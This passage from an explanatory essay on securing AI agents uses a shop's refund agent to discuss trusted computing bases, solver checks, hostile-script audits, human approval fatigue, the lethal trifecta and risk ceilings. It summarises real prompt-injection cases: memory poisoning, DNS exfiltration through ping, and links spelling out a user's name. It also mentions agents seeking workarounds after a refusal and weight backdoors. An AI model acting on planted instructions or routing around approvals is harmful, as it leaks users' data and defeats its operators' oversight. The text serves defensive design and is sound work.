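Now the solver finds r = 200 and a = 200, which is the second of the three refunds. The developer sends this result back to the model, which writes a new draft based on the total. The new draft passes the check on totals but fails the original check, where the solver finds r = −300 and a = 500. An attacker could reach that state by first requesting a refund of minus €300, which the new draft allows. A third draft fixes this by refusing amounts of zero or less.

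| The draft allows a refund if | Single refund above €200 without approval | Total taken above €200 without approval |
|---|---|---|
| a ≤ 200, or m | None possible | r = 200, a = 200 |
| r + a ≤ 200, or m | r = −300, a = 500 | None possible |
| a > 0, and either r + a ≤ 200 or m | None possible if r ≥ 0 | None possible |

The last row relies on *r* never being negative, which the developer can also prove. Each order starts with *r* = 0, and the solver confirms that if *r* is zero or more before a refund the draft allows, it is still zero or more afterwards. So *r* can't become negative after any number of refunds.

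A rule that refused every refund would also pass both checks, so the developer should have the solver confirm that the rule allows an ordinary €50 refund on a new order.

With these checks, the shop can accept a draft from anyone. If an attacker's draft made an exception for order 7731904 and the formula included the order number, the solver would find that order. But the checks work only if a person writes the specification, or at least reads and understands it. If the model writes both the rule and the specification, an attacker who controls the model can leave the totals out of the specification, and the rule that allows split refunds will pass the solver's check.

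### What proof, testing and review leave to trust

The shop could instead test the model's code or have a person read it. Each method leaves something different to trust.

| Method | What a pass means | What the shop still has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Proof | No input covered by the formula breaks the specification | The specification, the checker, and the match between the formula and the running system |
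| Testing | The tested inputs gave the expected results | The expected results, and the code's behaviour on every other input |
| Human review | The reviewer found no fault | The reviewer's skill, attention and honesty |

Testing is weak against a hostile author. If the shop has ten million orders and tests the gate on 10,000 chosen at random, the sample has a 0.1 percent chance of including order 7731904. A reviewer would probably notice that number in a six-line rule but could easily miss it in a change of several thousand lines.

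Proof has a different weakness, because the solver checks a formula, not the running system. If the gate and the payment provider use different units, the proof about *a* still holds but the provider pays the wrong amount. A test that sends one refund through the whole system would reveal this. Inc. Russia reports that the company Antithesis spent millions of dollars on formal verification, then found more flaws in the verified code with its own tests.

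Tether's proofs have a similar gap. They cover actions such as "copy" and "upload", but not the step that infers these actions from system calls. Sistla and colleagues therefore test that step by carrying out the same data flow in many ways and comparing the results. The hard-link problem was a fault in this step, so a proof about the policy couldn't have revealed it.

The checker is also part of the trusted computing base. When a solver finds a violation, anyone can confirm it by putting the numbers into the rule. When it reports that none exists, the shop has to trust the solver, which is a large program. Some solvers can also produce a proof that a smaller checker can verify, as in Necula's proof-carrying code.

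The hardest thing to check is whether the formula captures what the shop wants. The specification above limits refunds per order, so a customer with five orders can still get €1,000 without approval. The shop has to decide whether that is acceptable, since no solver can determine what it intended. A human reviewer might notice the problem, which is a good reason to spend limited review time on the specification and leave the code to the solver.

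AI is making proofs much cheaper. Inc. Russia describes an AI tool that verified the messaging app Signal's protocol in half a day for less than $500, whereas a similar project had taken three specialists five months. But Metz points out in *Cyber Defence* that someone first has to specify how the software should behave, and that designers can't anticipate everything that will go wrong in use. June Andronick and Gerwin Klein, who run the verification company Proofcraft, warn that having AI write the specifications may give developers a false sense of security.

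### Policies written for a single task

The shop can write its specification once and use it for years, but a general-purpose agent may need a new policy for every request. Christodorescu and colleagues explain that an ordinary phone app has a developer who knows its purpose and code that others can analyse, so the developer can request suitable permissions in advance. An agent has only the user's request, which is often vague and comes from someone who may know nothing about security.

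One response is to have a model write the policy. Progent has its own language for rules about tool calls. People can write the rules, or a model can generate and update them for each task. Christodorescu and colleagues cite tests in which Progent reduced attack success from 41.2 to 2.2 percent. The rate was higher in the *Kairos* comparison, where a model derived the rules. Progent enforces its rules, but a generated rule may be too permissive. Christodorescu and colleagues count models that create policies as another probabilistic trusted computing base, and say that existing work doesn't solve the problem of specifying policies.

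A solver can't solve this problem either, because it needs a specification to compare the policy with. In the GitLab example, the specification is that the agent may comment on issue 745 and do nothing else. If software could already derive that from the user's sentence, we wouldn't need a model to write the policy.

An operator can put a fixed policy above the generated one and permit an action only if both allow it. Tether's language has a "require" clause for this, and Sistla and colleagues proved that no other rule can override a required policy. The fixed policy might forbid the GitLab agent from deleting projects or adding members. The model that generates the other policy is then outside the trusted computing base for those prohibitions, but it is still inside for the rule that the agent may write only on issue 745.

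Fixed policies also take work to develop. Sistla and colleagues note that practical policies for SELinux, an access-control system for Linux, took about five years.

Follow-up requests add another difficulty. Suppose that after the comment, the user asks the agent to summarize the same issue. The harness could clear the context and generate a new policy from the new request alone. Christodorescu and colleagues consider this secure, but the agent loses what it has learned. If the harness keeps the context, strangers' comments on the issue can influence the model that writes the new policy.

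They propose policy languages that let software work out how each new policy changes the agent's total permissions. To summarise the issue, the agent needs to read it but not write to it. If the new policy also let the agent edit other issues, the harness could detect the extra permission and ask the user before granting it. They also suggest an assistant that discusses unclear requests with the user before writing the policy.

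## Auditing a design for hidden reliance on the model

The designer of the improved refund agent claims that the model is outside the trusted computing base for the first four invariants. To confirm this, a reviewer has to find out what the checks depend on in the running system and whether a model can influence any of those dependencies. An architecture diagram isn't enough, because it shows only where the designer meant the checks to be.

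### Listing what the checks depend on

The reviewer starts by listing, for each invariant, every program, file, account and person that could affect whether it holds. The reviewer then notes who can alter each item and whether it takes in anything a model produced.

Designers tend to list only their own code in the trusted computing base. *AGATE* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate that judges tool calls by fixed rules and plugs into existing harnesses. Its trusted computing base includes the gate, its adapters and its records, as well as the parts of each harness that intercept calls, report a person's approval and protect the policy files. These parts differ between harnesses. On DeepSeek Harness the gate could stop a call, but at the point tested in OpenCode it could only record that the call broke a rule. A reviewer who read the gate's rules but not the adapter would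 have missed this difference.

Optional features also add to the trusted computing base when they are turned on. Turning on the desktop interface of *Agent libOS*, for example, adds the web software behind it and the packages that software is built from.

For the refund agent, the inventory reveals a problem with the third invariant, that customer data goes only to the address on file. The harness sends the order record to the quarantined model for every ticket. If an outside company runs that model, the company receives customer data each time, however well the model behaves. *Agent libOS* treats a model call as a transfer to a recipient, which needs clearance like any other transfer. The shop must either run the model itself or reword the invariant to allow the transfer.

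### Replacing the model with a script

The reviewer then disconnects the model and connects a script that can send any output, including arbitrary tool calls.

1. Connect the script at the point where the model's answers enter the harness, and leave the rest of the deployment as it is. If the design uses several models, the script answers for all of them, including any that filter or judge.
2. Give the script what a well-informed attacker would know, such as the rules, the tool names and other customers' order numbers.
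3. For each invariant, send the calls that would break it. Then try malformed calls, negative amounts, simultaneous requests and tools that aren't on the list.
4. Send ordinary requests as well, because a gate that refuses everything would otherwise pass.
5. Look for the effects where they would occur: in the payment provider's test account, the mail log and the network traffic. An error message from the gate doesn't prove that nothing happened.
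6. Record which invariants failed, and which output broke each one.

*Agent libOS* reports a test of this kind, with 33 scripted tasks and no model. The full system carried out 119 effects, none unauthorized, and refused nothing it should have allowed. When the same scripts ran through a wrapper that asks for confirmation, 20 of 64 effects were unauthorized. The wrapper was deliberately basic, so the comparison is weak evidence about real products.

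The same test was repeated with one protection removed at a time, which is a good way to check the test itself. Without the separation between agents' memory, 2 of 121 effects were unauthorized, but the number stayed at zero when the approval check at the point of action was removed. So these scripts can't show what that check contributes to security, and a reviewer would need to add scripts that can.

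The test should use the real deployment and continue monitoring after each call, as two observations from AGATE show. One probe tested whether the gate protected its own files, but it used their default location and the deployment stored them elsewhere, so access to the real files remained untested. In another deployment, an effect occurred about 25 seconds after the tool had finished, and the log contained no corresponding event.

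If the script breaks an invariant, some model is inside the trusted computing base for that invariant. The reviewer can find out which by having the script replace the outputs of one model at a time, though some failures occur only when two models misbehave together. A run that breaks no invariant is weaker evidence, because the script tries only a limited number of outputs. The reviewer still has to know what blocks each attack.

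### Judges that can say yes

A design can rely on a model again without anyone deciding that it should. The most visible case is a second model that judges the first model's proposed actions.

*AgentKernel* (Zou, Guo and colleagues, 2026) proposes an operating-system layer for agents. Fixed rules check each tool call. If they can't settle a case, a language model judges whether the action fits the user's goal. The layer then lists the files and network addresses that the tool may use, and the Linux kernel enforces that list. The kernel's enforcement doesn't depend on any model, but the list may be too generous if the model judged wrongly.

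Zou and colleagues include the logic of all their protections in the trusted computing base. The base therefore includes this judge and a model that screens incoming text for attacks. They list the screening model's blind spots among the remaining risks. If the judge fails, other limits still apply because they are set in advance in the agent's signed identity and the tool's declared permissions.

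If an invariant fails when the script answers "allow" in the judge's place, the design has this kind of reliance. The fix is to let the judge add restrictions but never grant permission. In *Agent libOS*, an optional classifier can block an automatic approval or send a request to a person, but it can't grant a permission that the fixed rules withhold. Those rules still apply if an attacker controls the classifier and stops it from blocking or escalating anything.

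Some fixed rules also depend on how the model behaves. In one AGATE test, a file falsely stated that the user had approved the permanent deletion of emails. The gate blocked the agent's first attempt because it contained text from an untrusted source. The agent then reworded its request, and the call to the simulated deletion tool went through. The check contained no model, but it worked only when the model copied untrusted text closely. The gate should have required the user's genuine approval for the deletion.

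### Files, commands and displays

The reviewer should next look for files that the agent can write and that the system later trusts. Amp's list of permitted commands was one, and an agent's memory is another that is easier to overlook. The attack on the ChatGPT app for macOS planted instructions in the app's memories, so the app kept sending the user's conversations to the attacker.

Zhang and colleagues tested a case similar to the refund agent, in which a memory file contained a claim that the user had approved certain refunds indefinitely. When the operator had permitted no tools in advance, AGATE refused the refund because it had no record of an approval. If the operator had permitted the refund tool in general, AGATE would not have required an approval and would have relied only on its checks on the data.

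The fix is to store policies and approvals where the agent's account can't write. When an agent needs a memory, AGATE saves each change as a draft until an operator accepts it. This covers the agent's file-writing tools, but a shell command that changes the same file needs a separate check.

Commands that look harmless can have side effects. Claude Code asked for approval before running many commands that could send data out, but it allowed `ping`, which tests whether a computer is reachable. `ping` first looks up the computer's name, and an attacker who runs the server that answers the lookup can read whatever the name contains. Planted text got Claude Code to put secret keys in the name. An audit should therefore treat any general-purpose program on a list of permitted commands as a warning sign.

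The fix is to give the agent narrow operations instead of whole programs. Git, which programmers use to track versions of code, has options and settings that can start other programs or choose where data goes. *Agent libOS* therefore gives the agent separate operations for tasks such as comparing versions, and doesn't accept arbitrary Git arguments. The refund agent has no command line, but its firewall should still block name lookups.

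Programs that receive the agent's output can also be vulnerable. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a command-line tool that passed a model's output to the terminal, which executed control codes hidden in the text. In DeepSeek's web app, model output ran as a script in the user's browser and stole the token that kept the user logged in.

For the refund agent, the dangerous display is the approval page. If it renders the customer's ticket as HTML instead of plain text, a script in the ticket could run in the manager's browser and press "approve". The gate would then find a valid approval and pay the refund. The shop should display all text from tickets and models as plain text, and the audit should include a ticket with such a script.

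### When a person approves

The refund agent's first invariant requires human approval, so the managers who approve refunds are inside the trusted computing base for that invariant. If they based their decisions on a summary the model wrote, the model would be inside too. The approval page therefore takes its figures from the gate's records.

An accurate page doesn't help if nobody reads it. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) analyses 290 reports and finds that the user's review played a part in 105. In 80 of them, the user had turned on automatic approval, in some cases to avoid answering hundreds of prompts in a session. In 31, including some of the same reports, the prompt didn't tell the user enough, typically because it showed a command but not what it would do to the user's files. For example, a prompt to run `python3 setup.py` looks routine but doesn't show what the script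 contains.

*Habituation at the Gate* (2026) measured how habits change over time, though in code review rather than action approval. It followed 400 people through 11,429 reviews of agent-submitted code. As reviewers gained experience, their approval rate rose by 14.5 percentage points and they put 22 percent less effort into comments on specific lines. Approval of code from human authors fell in the same projects over the same period. The study attributes the change in reviewing to habit under a growing workload. Reviewers may also have learned that the agents' code was usually good, and the finding that code changes hadn't become smaller doesn't rule this out.

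Interviews and a survey in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) support the habit explanation. Participants described clicking through familiar prompts and skipping review when they were short of time. However, *From Delegation to Action Approval* (2026) cites usage data in which experienced Claude Code users turned on automatic approval more often but also interrupted the agent more often, so experience doesn't simply make people careless. They may be watching the work as a whole instead of checking each step. That can suit a programmer who can undo a change, but it's a poor way to control payments.

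The gate should rarely require approval, which the €200 threshold already helps with, and the page should show earlier refunds on the order. In the redesigned agent, each approval already works only once. AGATE's approvals last 30 minutes and allow three uses by default, so a shop that used AGATE would have to reduce the limit to one use.

The gate should also limit how many approval requests it forwards for each order. According to *Let the Agent Do It?*, agents look for another way to do the job after a person refuses permission, and a hostile model could keep asking until a tired manager agrees. The shop can test how carefully its managers read requests by adding a few fake ones they should refuse and counting how many they approve.

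### Eleven attacks by failed principle

Christodorescu and colleagues collected eleven attacks and named the security principles that the product violated in each. These attacks are a useful guide to which faults to look for. The table uses the case descriptions to count how many attacks involved a violation of each principle, and gives a repair for each principle.

| Failed principle | Attacks | Repair |
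|---|---|---|
| Secure information flow: data moves only where the policy allows | All 11 | Track where data came from and restrict where it can go |
| Least privilege | 6: Microsoft 365 Copilot, Devin (two attacks), Cursor, Claude Code, AI ClickFix | Remove the tool or permission, or narrow it to the task |
| Complete mediation | 4: Copilot, DeepSeek, the command-line tool, Cursor | Check every action and output where it takes effect |
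| Tamper resistance of the TCB | 3: ChatGPT's memory, Amp, Cursor | Move settings and memory out of the agent's reach |
| Human weak link | 1: AI ClickFix | Separate web content from powerful tools |

The smaller counts are approximate because the paper's summary table lists fewer principles for Cursor and adds the human weak link for an attack on ChatGPT Operator, a browsing agent. The researchers chose the attacks to show a variety of faults, so the counts don't measure how common each fault is.

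Information flow fails in every case partly because the researchers count it as a violation when an agent acts on instructions from an unknown source. That describes prompt injection in general, so this row doesn't help much in locating a fault. Least privilege is more informative, because in six of the eleven attacks the agent had a broader permission than its task required, and an operator could have narrowed it without changing the model.

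In the only case labeled "human weak link", a web page tricked an agent, not a person, into copying a hidden command and pasting it into a terminal. The Cursor attack doesn't have this label, although it worked only after a developer had switched off confirmation. The case studies are therefore weak evidence about human approval, and the studies of approval habits are a better guide.

A repair can also bring a model back into the trusted computing base. After the attack on ChatGPT's memory, the app began checking web addresses before connecting to them. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that judging whether an address is trustworthy often takes a classifier, and so does removing hidden instructions from ordinary text. The shop can avoid this because its agent needs only a few connections, which a person can list.

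### The size of what remains

When the model is outside the security boundary, security depends on ordinary software, sometimes a lot of it. The designers of three recent systems describe their trusted computing bases as follows.

| System | Components its designers trust | Can a model permit an action? |
|---|---|---|
| *Agent libOS* | The runtime and its add-ons, the services that carry out actions, Python, storage, the operating system and the person who approves | No |
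| AgentKernel, by Zou and colleagues | A remote identity registry, a local security service with its protection modules, three adapters, part of the Linux kernel and the cryptography | Yes, when fixed rules can't decide |
| AGATE, by Zhang and colleagues | The gate, its adapters, policies and records, and the parts of the host harness it relies on | No |

AGATE has the shortest list, but its base isn't necessarily the smallest, because the list omits the language runtime and operating system that its gate also depends on. *Agent libOS* lists both. The only part of the Linux kernel on AgentKernel's list is the part that filters what programs do, but its security argument depends on the rest of the kernel being uncompromised. Zou and colleagues explicitly don't claim a small base. None of the three bases looks small enough for the complete analysis that Anderson wanted.

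Taking the model out of the base therefore leaves attackers to look for bugs in this software, which models are making easier to find. Unmitigated Risk's *Smaller, Provable, and on Hardware You Own and Operate* quotes the security researcher Dino Dai Zovi's argument that if AI makes it 10 to 100 times easier for attackers to find and exploit vulnerabilities, unnecessary software becomes a liability 10 to 100 times as large. The multiplier is assumed, not measured, and the blog's author is building a product based on small trusted components. But the reasoning also holds for a smaller multiplier. A company might once have planned to remove an unused component within five years, assuming nobody would find its bugs before then.

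In an agent deployment, the attacker may not need their own model, because a compromised agent is already connected to the gate and can try one odd request after another. Before it opens, the shop can have a model search its gate for bugs, as Sistla and colleagues did with Tether. Removing every tool, adapter and display that the agent doesn't need leaves less to search.

### After a model upgrade

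Suppose the supplier of the refund agent's model releases a new version. If the model is outside the trusted computing base for an invariant, the evidence for that invariant remains valid. The reviewer tested the gate with a script, so the results didn't depend on the old weights. If the model is inside it, the shop has to collect the evidence again, because the new version may fail on tickets that the old one handled correctly.

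*Agent libOS* reports scripted results, which concern only the software, and tests with a real model, in which all 12 runs were safe and completed their task. The real-model results apply only to the model and settings used, so an operator who changes the model should repeat those tests but can keep the scripted results.

An upgrade can bring more than new weights, though. If the new version includes a web search that the supplier runs on its own servers, the agent has a new way to send data out that the shop's firewall can't monitor, so the inventory for the third invariant needs another review. The harness may also need new code to read the model's tool calls, and that code needs testing.

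The upgrade can also affect the managers. If the new model proposes large refunds ten times as often, the gate will still stop every one that lacks approval, but the managers will have ten times as many requests to read. They are inside the trusted computing base for the first invariant, so the shop should track how many requests they receive and how many they approve.

If the design includes a model as judge, replacing the agent's model makes it uncertain again how well the judge works, even if the judge hasn't changed. The judge's record is based on catching the old model's mistakes, and the new model may make different ones.

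### The completed audit

The table shows the audit of the redesigned refund agent after the repairs. The model is outside the trusted computing base for all four invariants listed. The table omits the fifth invariant because the script can break it by answering that a ticket merits a refund.

| Invariant, as reworded | What upholds it | What the shop still has to trust | What the script tries | Result, and what would reopen it |
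|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. No order has more than €200 refunded without human approval | The gate adds up refunds and requires an approval for the exact order and amount | The gate, order database, login system, approval page, managers and payment service | A €5,000 refund, three of €200, two at the same moment, a made-up approval, a script in the ticket, 500 approval requests | Holds. Reopen after a change to the gate or the page, or a jump in approval requests |
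| 2. A ticket gives access only to its own customer's data | The gate compares the order's owner with the logged-in customer, and each ticket starts a fresh session | The login system, gate, order database and the code that clears each session | A neighbour's order number, a note saved for the next ticket | Holds. Reopen if the agent gets a memory that lasts between tickets |
| 3. Customer data goes only to the address on file and the service that runs the model | The interpreter checks who may receive each email, emails are plain text without links, and the firewall blocks other connections and name lookups | The interpreter, labelling code, customer records, login and mail systems, firewall and the company that runs the model | A thief's address, an order history encoded in an email to a supplier, an invisible image, a name lookup that contains data | Holds. Reopen after a new tool, a new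 recipient or a new built-in model feature |
| 4. Payment keys never leave their store | The payment service signs requests itself and has no function that returns a key | The payment service, its machine and its administrators | A request for the key through every tool, errors that might reveal it, a direct call to the provider | Holds. Reopen if the provider starts to require the key in each request, or if someone turns on detailed error logs |

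## Rules that only a model can apply

The audit left out the fifth invariant, that refunds go only to customers whose account of the problem merits one. Suppose one customer writes, "The kettle has leaked from the base since the first day," and another writes, "The kettle has leaked since my son took the base apart." Only the first account merits a refund, but a program that looks for "kettle" and "leaked" would treat the two alike. The developer could add a rule about sons, but it would miss a customer whose daughter took the base apart. Anyone who learns which words the program accepts could also use them to get a refund.

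Other rules about meaning are just as hard to check. Code can confirm that every figure in a summary also appears in the original document, but the summary can still draw the wrong conclusion. Labels can keep a customer's record out of an email to a supplier, but they don't show whether "she won't be travelling this spring" reveals a pregnancy to someone who knows her.

A model would still be inside the trusted computing base for such rules even if it never obeyed an injected instruction. Christodorescu and colleagues point out that if a model acts on data, its output has to reflect that data, whether or not the data contains instructions. The ticket is supposed to influence the refund decision. Code can carry out the decision and limit the size of the refund, but a model or a person has to make the decision, so security depends on that model or person.

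When only a model can apply a rule, a designer can narrow the rule until code can check it, withhold the capability that makes wrong judgements dangerous, give the decision to a person, or accept some wrong decisions and limit the harm they cause. It makes sense to try these in order, because the earlier options leave less to the model's judgement.

### Narrowing the rule

The shop can replace most of the fifth invariant with a rule that the gate pays if the warehouse scanned the returned item within 30 days of delivery. The scan comes from the warehouse's system, so the model can't invent it, and the customer's story no longer matters. But a scan proves only that a parcel arrived. If the shop wants to be sure that the parcel contains a kettle, the staff who open parcels become part of the trusted computing base.

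Similar substitutions work elsewhere. An agent can return exact quotations instead of a summary, and code can then find them in the original. It can also fill in a fixed message template from a few approved fields instead of writing freely.

The narrow rule denies refunds to some customers who deserve them, such as one whose lamp arrived in splinters and isn't worth posting back. Bhattarai and Vu discuss the objection that a fixed set of permitted actions is too restrictive for practical use. They reply that every useful deployment restricts the agent somehow, so the choice is between restrictions written in code and restrictions that the model has to infer. That is a good reason to write the rule in code, but if the shop wants to help the customer with the lamp, it needs a separate route for refunds without a return, and a person or a model has to read those tickets.

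### The lethal trifecta and the Rule of Two

Two rules of thumb help a designer decide which capability to withhold from an agent. In *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, Willison (2025) named three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to communicate externally. An attacker can put instructions in the untrusted content that lead the agent to fetch the private data and send it out. Willison advises against combining all three.

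The easiest capability to remove is usually external communication. In *30 posts tagged “lethal-trifecta”*, Willison welcomes OpenAI's Lockdown Mode for ChatGPT, which limits outgoing network requests by fixed rules that no model evaluates. An injection can still make an answer wrong, but it has fewer ways to get data out. He adds that the mode's existence implies that ChatGPT's default settings don't protect robustly against a determined attacker.

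External communication is hard to remove completely. Claude's web tool could open only addresses that the user had typed or a search had returned, so an attacker could not make it build an address out of private data. But the tool could also follow links on pages it had already opened. Ayush Paul built a site with a link for each letter of the alphabet and a notice telling AI assistants to find their user's profile by following the links that spelled the user's name. Claude did so, which left the name in the site's log. Paul also obtained the user's home city and employer before Anthropic stopped the tool from following such links.

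The trifecta covers only data theft. If an agent could pay refunds but had no access to private data, the trifecta wouldn't apply, yet a customer could still talk it into paying €180 for a working coffee machine. Meta's *Agents Rule of Two* (2025) covers more cases. Until researchers can reliably detect and refuse prompt injections, it states, an agent should have at most two of these properties in one session:

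- [A] it can process untrustworthy inputs
- [B] it can access sensitive systems or private data
- [C] it can change state or communicate externally

An agent that needs all three must not act without supervision, which can be human approval or "another reliable means of validation". Meta's examples include a travel assistant that reads web pages and knows the user's details, but asks before it books anything [AB]. A research assistant may browse freely and fill in forms, but only in a sandbox without the user's logins [AC]. A coding agent may change production systems, but reads only material from approved authors [BC]. An agent can also change configuration during a session, for example by browsing the web first and then losing its ability to communicate before it opens internal systems.

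In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) called this the best practical advice available, but objected that Meta's diagram labelled every pair of properties "safe", when an agent that reads untrusted text and can change things may do harm even without access to private data. Mick Ayzenberg of Meta replied that [B] includes any sensitive system, so an agent without [B] can change only things that don't matter, such as files in a sandbox. Meta also changed the label to "lower risk".

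The reply answers the objection, but it makes the properties harder to count. The refund tool gives the agent both [B] and [C], because it reaches a sensitive system and changes its state. Reading a ticket adds [A]. The shop could remove [A] by having customers choose a reason from a menu, which also narrows the rule. It could remove the refund tool and have the agent write a recommendation for a clerk. Or it could keep all three properties and supply the validation that Meta requires. The gate reliably validates the €200 limit, but it cannot validate the judgement that a ticket merits a refund.

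The Rule of Two also assumes that attacks come through the agent's inputs. A date-triggered backdoor in the weights would work even in a [BC] agent that had never read untrusted text. Meta presents the rule as a supplement to least privilege and other security principles. It also plans to research oversight agents that could provide the required supervision, and any such agent would become part of the trusted computing base.

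### Giving the decision to a person

A clerk who reads the ticket can apply the fifth invariant without a model. The earlier warnings about tired approvers still apply, but newer figures suggest that the form of the question matters. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users reject 3 percent of requests to approve a single action but 39 percent of the plans Claude presents. Plans probably need more correction than single commands, but people may also read them more carefully. The shop should therefore show the clerk the whole ticket and ask which fault it describes, not just display a button marked "approve".

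A person isn't necessarily the better judge. Anthropic commissioned a study in which 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks and saw one permission prompt that contained a clearly dangerous command. The testers refused it 13.6 percent of the time, while auto mode, a model-based check, blocked 89 percent of the same commands. Anthropic was studying its own product, and the testers had less to lose because they weren't working on their own code. The commands also weren't written to fool auto mode. Even so, the gap is large enough that a designer shouldn't assume that adding a person makes a decision safer.

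### Accepting mistakes and limiting their cost

Suppose the shop lets the model decide on refunds of up to €200 without a return. Its yearly cost from wrong decisions is then:

cost = (hostile tickets × share that succeed × loss per success) + (honest tickets × share refused × cost per refusal)

These figures are assumptions. The shop receives 1,000 hostile tickets a year, each for €200, and 2 percent succeed, so it loses €4,000. It receives another 300 honest tickets a year, for €40 on average, and the model wrongly refuses 5 percent of them, or 15. If each wrong refusal costs the shop €100 in complaints and lost orders, that adds €1,500.

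Suppose the developer makes the model stricter, which halves the success rate of hostile tickets but triples the number of wrong refusals. The table shows the original and stricter settings, before and after attackers find a text that works much better.

| Setting | Hostile tickets that succeed | Paid to attackers | Cost of wrong refusals | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 2% | €4,000 | €1,500 | €5,500 |
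| Strict | 1% | €2,000 | €4,500 | €6,500 |
| Ordinary, better attack | 60% | €120,000 | €1,500 | €121,500 |
| Strict, better attack | 30% | €60,000 | €4,500 | €64,500 |

The strict setting costs the shop more in a quiet year but much less in a bad one. The shop can't choose well between the settings without knowing the success rate, which attackers can change overnight. The targeted attack on Claude Code's auto mode showed that a jump of this size is realistic.

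So the shop needs a limit that doesn't depend on the success rate. The gate can add up all automatic refunds made without a scanned return and stop issuing them at €2,000 a month, after which a clerk decides. Attackers can then take at most €24,000 a year through the model, whatever it does. This ceiling is also an invariant, and it passes the hostile-model test, so the model is outside the trusted computing base for the ceiling, although it is still inside for the fifth invariant.

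The period a ceiling covers matters as much as the amount. The earlier ceiling of €2,000 a day would stop a sudden rush of refunds, but the better attack in this example takes only about €330 a day, so it would never reach that ceiling.

A monthly ceiling can also hurt honest customers, who normally use about €1,000 of it. At a 60 percent success rate, attackers would use up the rest in less than a week, and about 20 of that month's 25 honest customers would have to wait for a clerk. The shop could reserve part of the allowance for customers with a long order history, which code can check. A sudden rise in spending should also trigger a warning well before the money runs out.

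Having a clerk read all 1,300 tickets at five minutes each would take about 108 hours a year and cost €3,250 at €30 an hour. To be worth that cost, the clerk would have to prevent about 60 percent of the model's €5,500 in losses in the quiet year, but only 3 percent of its losses in the bad year.

### Damage that can't be undone

A ceiling works for refunds because each mistake costs a known amount and the amounts add up. Many mistakes can't be measured that way. When Anthropic graded harmful actions in Claude Code sessions from 0 to 10, much of the grade depended on whether someone could undo them. Overwriting a scratch file scored 0, deleting rows from a production database scored 7, and leaking a company's entire source code scored 10.

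The shop can make some of its mistakes easier to undo. It can hold each refund for three days before paying, or give store credit that it can cancel until the customer spends it. Either measure gives a clerk time to notice that 30 tickets contain the same paragraph. But a hold also delays refunds to honest customers, and it is useless if nobody looks at the refunds during that time.

The shop can't take back an email that reveals a customer's illness, and a limit of ten such emails a month would be absurd. It should therefore narrow its rules about disclosure or withhold the capability from the model, even if it lets a model decide about kettles.

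### What training can contribute

Training can make wrong decisions rarer. According to eSecurity Planet's *OpenAI Hardens ChatGPT Atlas Against Prompt Injection Attacks*, OpenAI trains language models to find multi-step attacks on its browser agent. When these models find a new class of attack, OpenAI trains the agent to resist it.

OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) describes this training as one part of a larger defence. Most attacks the company sees against ChatGPT are attempts to send secrets from a conversation to a third party. In most known cases, "these attacks fail because our safety training causes the agent to refuse". For the rest, OpenAI built Safe Url, which is meant to detect such a transfer and either block it or show the user what would be sent.

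Critics who want security to come from the architecture, such as Bhattarai and Vu, say that such defences "may reduce empirical attack rates but cannot provide deterministic guarantees". They argue that training affects a model's tendencies, while authorization determines what it is permitted to do.

The two sides mostly agree about the refund agent. In OpenAI's nearly identical example, customers will sometimes mislead a support agent, human or AI, who can give refunds. The company has to trust the agent to give refunds for the right reasons, while deterministic systems limit how much it can give. OpenAI's *Agent security in the enterprise* (2026) also warns that a valid credential doesn't establish which actions an agent is authorized to take. Bhattarai and Vu are optimistic that training can prevent harm done through permitted actions, a kind of harm their gate can't stop. Both positions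 support putting the €200 limit in code and using a well-trained model to judge the tickets.

They differ more over how far to rely on a low attack rate. In the test that Anthropic commissioned for auto mode, attackers tried 72 scenarios ten times each, and no attack succeeded against any of three Claude models with auto mode's checks on. Without the checks, the average success rate was 0.09 percent, or about two successes if each model faced all 720 attempts. The result is better evidence that the models' training is effective than that the checks are. But the attacks had been optimized against an older model, so the test didn't measure how well attacks optimized against the new ones would work.

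Anthropic says that auto mode "relies on classification systems and therefore does not eliminate risk", and it recommends that people review high-stakes changes themselves. Willison quotes Thariq Shihipar of Anthropic, who went further in public and wrote that the post should have been called "defeating the lethal trifecta". Willison would like to believe it but wants independent confirmation. He describes a software package whose instructions tell the agent to use a particular tool to download model files before running the tests. The tool steals data, but the step looks like ordinary setup, so he doesn't see how any version of auto mode could protect against it.

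Willison has long held that 99 percent is a failing grade in application security, so he rejected an argument in *The Economist* that AI engineers should work like Victorian bridge builders, who used extra iron because they couldn't be sure of its quality. He is right about secrets, where one successful attack may be enough. But the bridge builders' approach is reasonable for refunds under a fixed ceiling, because the shop can expect the model to fail on some tickets and set the ceiling at an amount it can afford to lose.

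### The National Cyber Security Centre's advice

In December 2025, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre published *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)* by David C, its technical director for platforms research. David C warns that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection misleads experienced developers into expecting an equally complete fix, which may never exist. David C calls the model an "inherently confusable deputy", after Hardy's compiler. Engineers can repair a compiler that misuses its authority, but for a model they can only reduce the chance and impact of an attack.

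The advice follows a European standard for AI security, ETSI TS 104 223, and has four parts. Developers and risk owners need to know that some risk will remain. Designers should concentrate on safeguards outside the model that restrict what the system can do. Designers can also make attacks harder, for example by marking which text is data, but they should be wary of lists of forbidden phrases and of any product that claims to "stop" prompt injection. Finally, operators should log enough to spot an attack in progress, including failed tool calls, because attackers usually need several attempts to get their text right.

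David C also passes on a design rule from an online discussion between Willison and Baibhav Bista. When a model processes text from someone, its privileges should drop to that person's. While reading a ticket, the refund agent could then do only what the customer could do, such as view the customer's own orders and request a refund, but not grant one. This rule is stricter than the shop's design and would send every refund without a return to a clerk.

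A shop that lets the model decide on refunds needs to monitor more than failed tool calls. If a customer's ticket manipulates the model into granting a €180 refund, the tool call looks normal and the log records a success. Someone at the shop needs to read a random sample of the tickets that led to refunds. If a clerk reads 20 a month and finds that ten describe no fault, customers are probably manipulating the model successfully much more often than before, and the shop should turn off automatic refunds until it knows why.

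David C's final test is whether the system's security can tolerate the remaining risk. If it can't, "it may not be a good use case for LLMs". A shop can let a model judge complaints about kettles if it can afford to lose €24,000 a year. Otherwise, it should lower the ceiling or have a clerk read the tickets.
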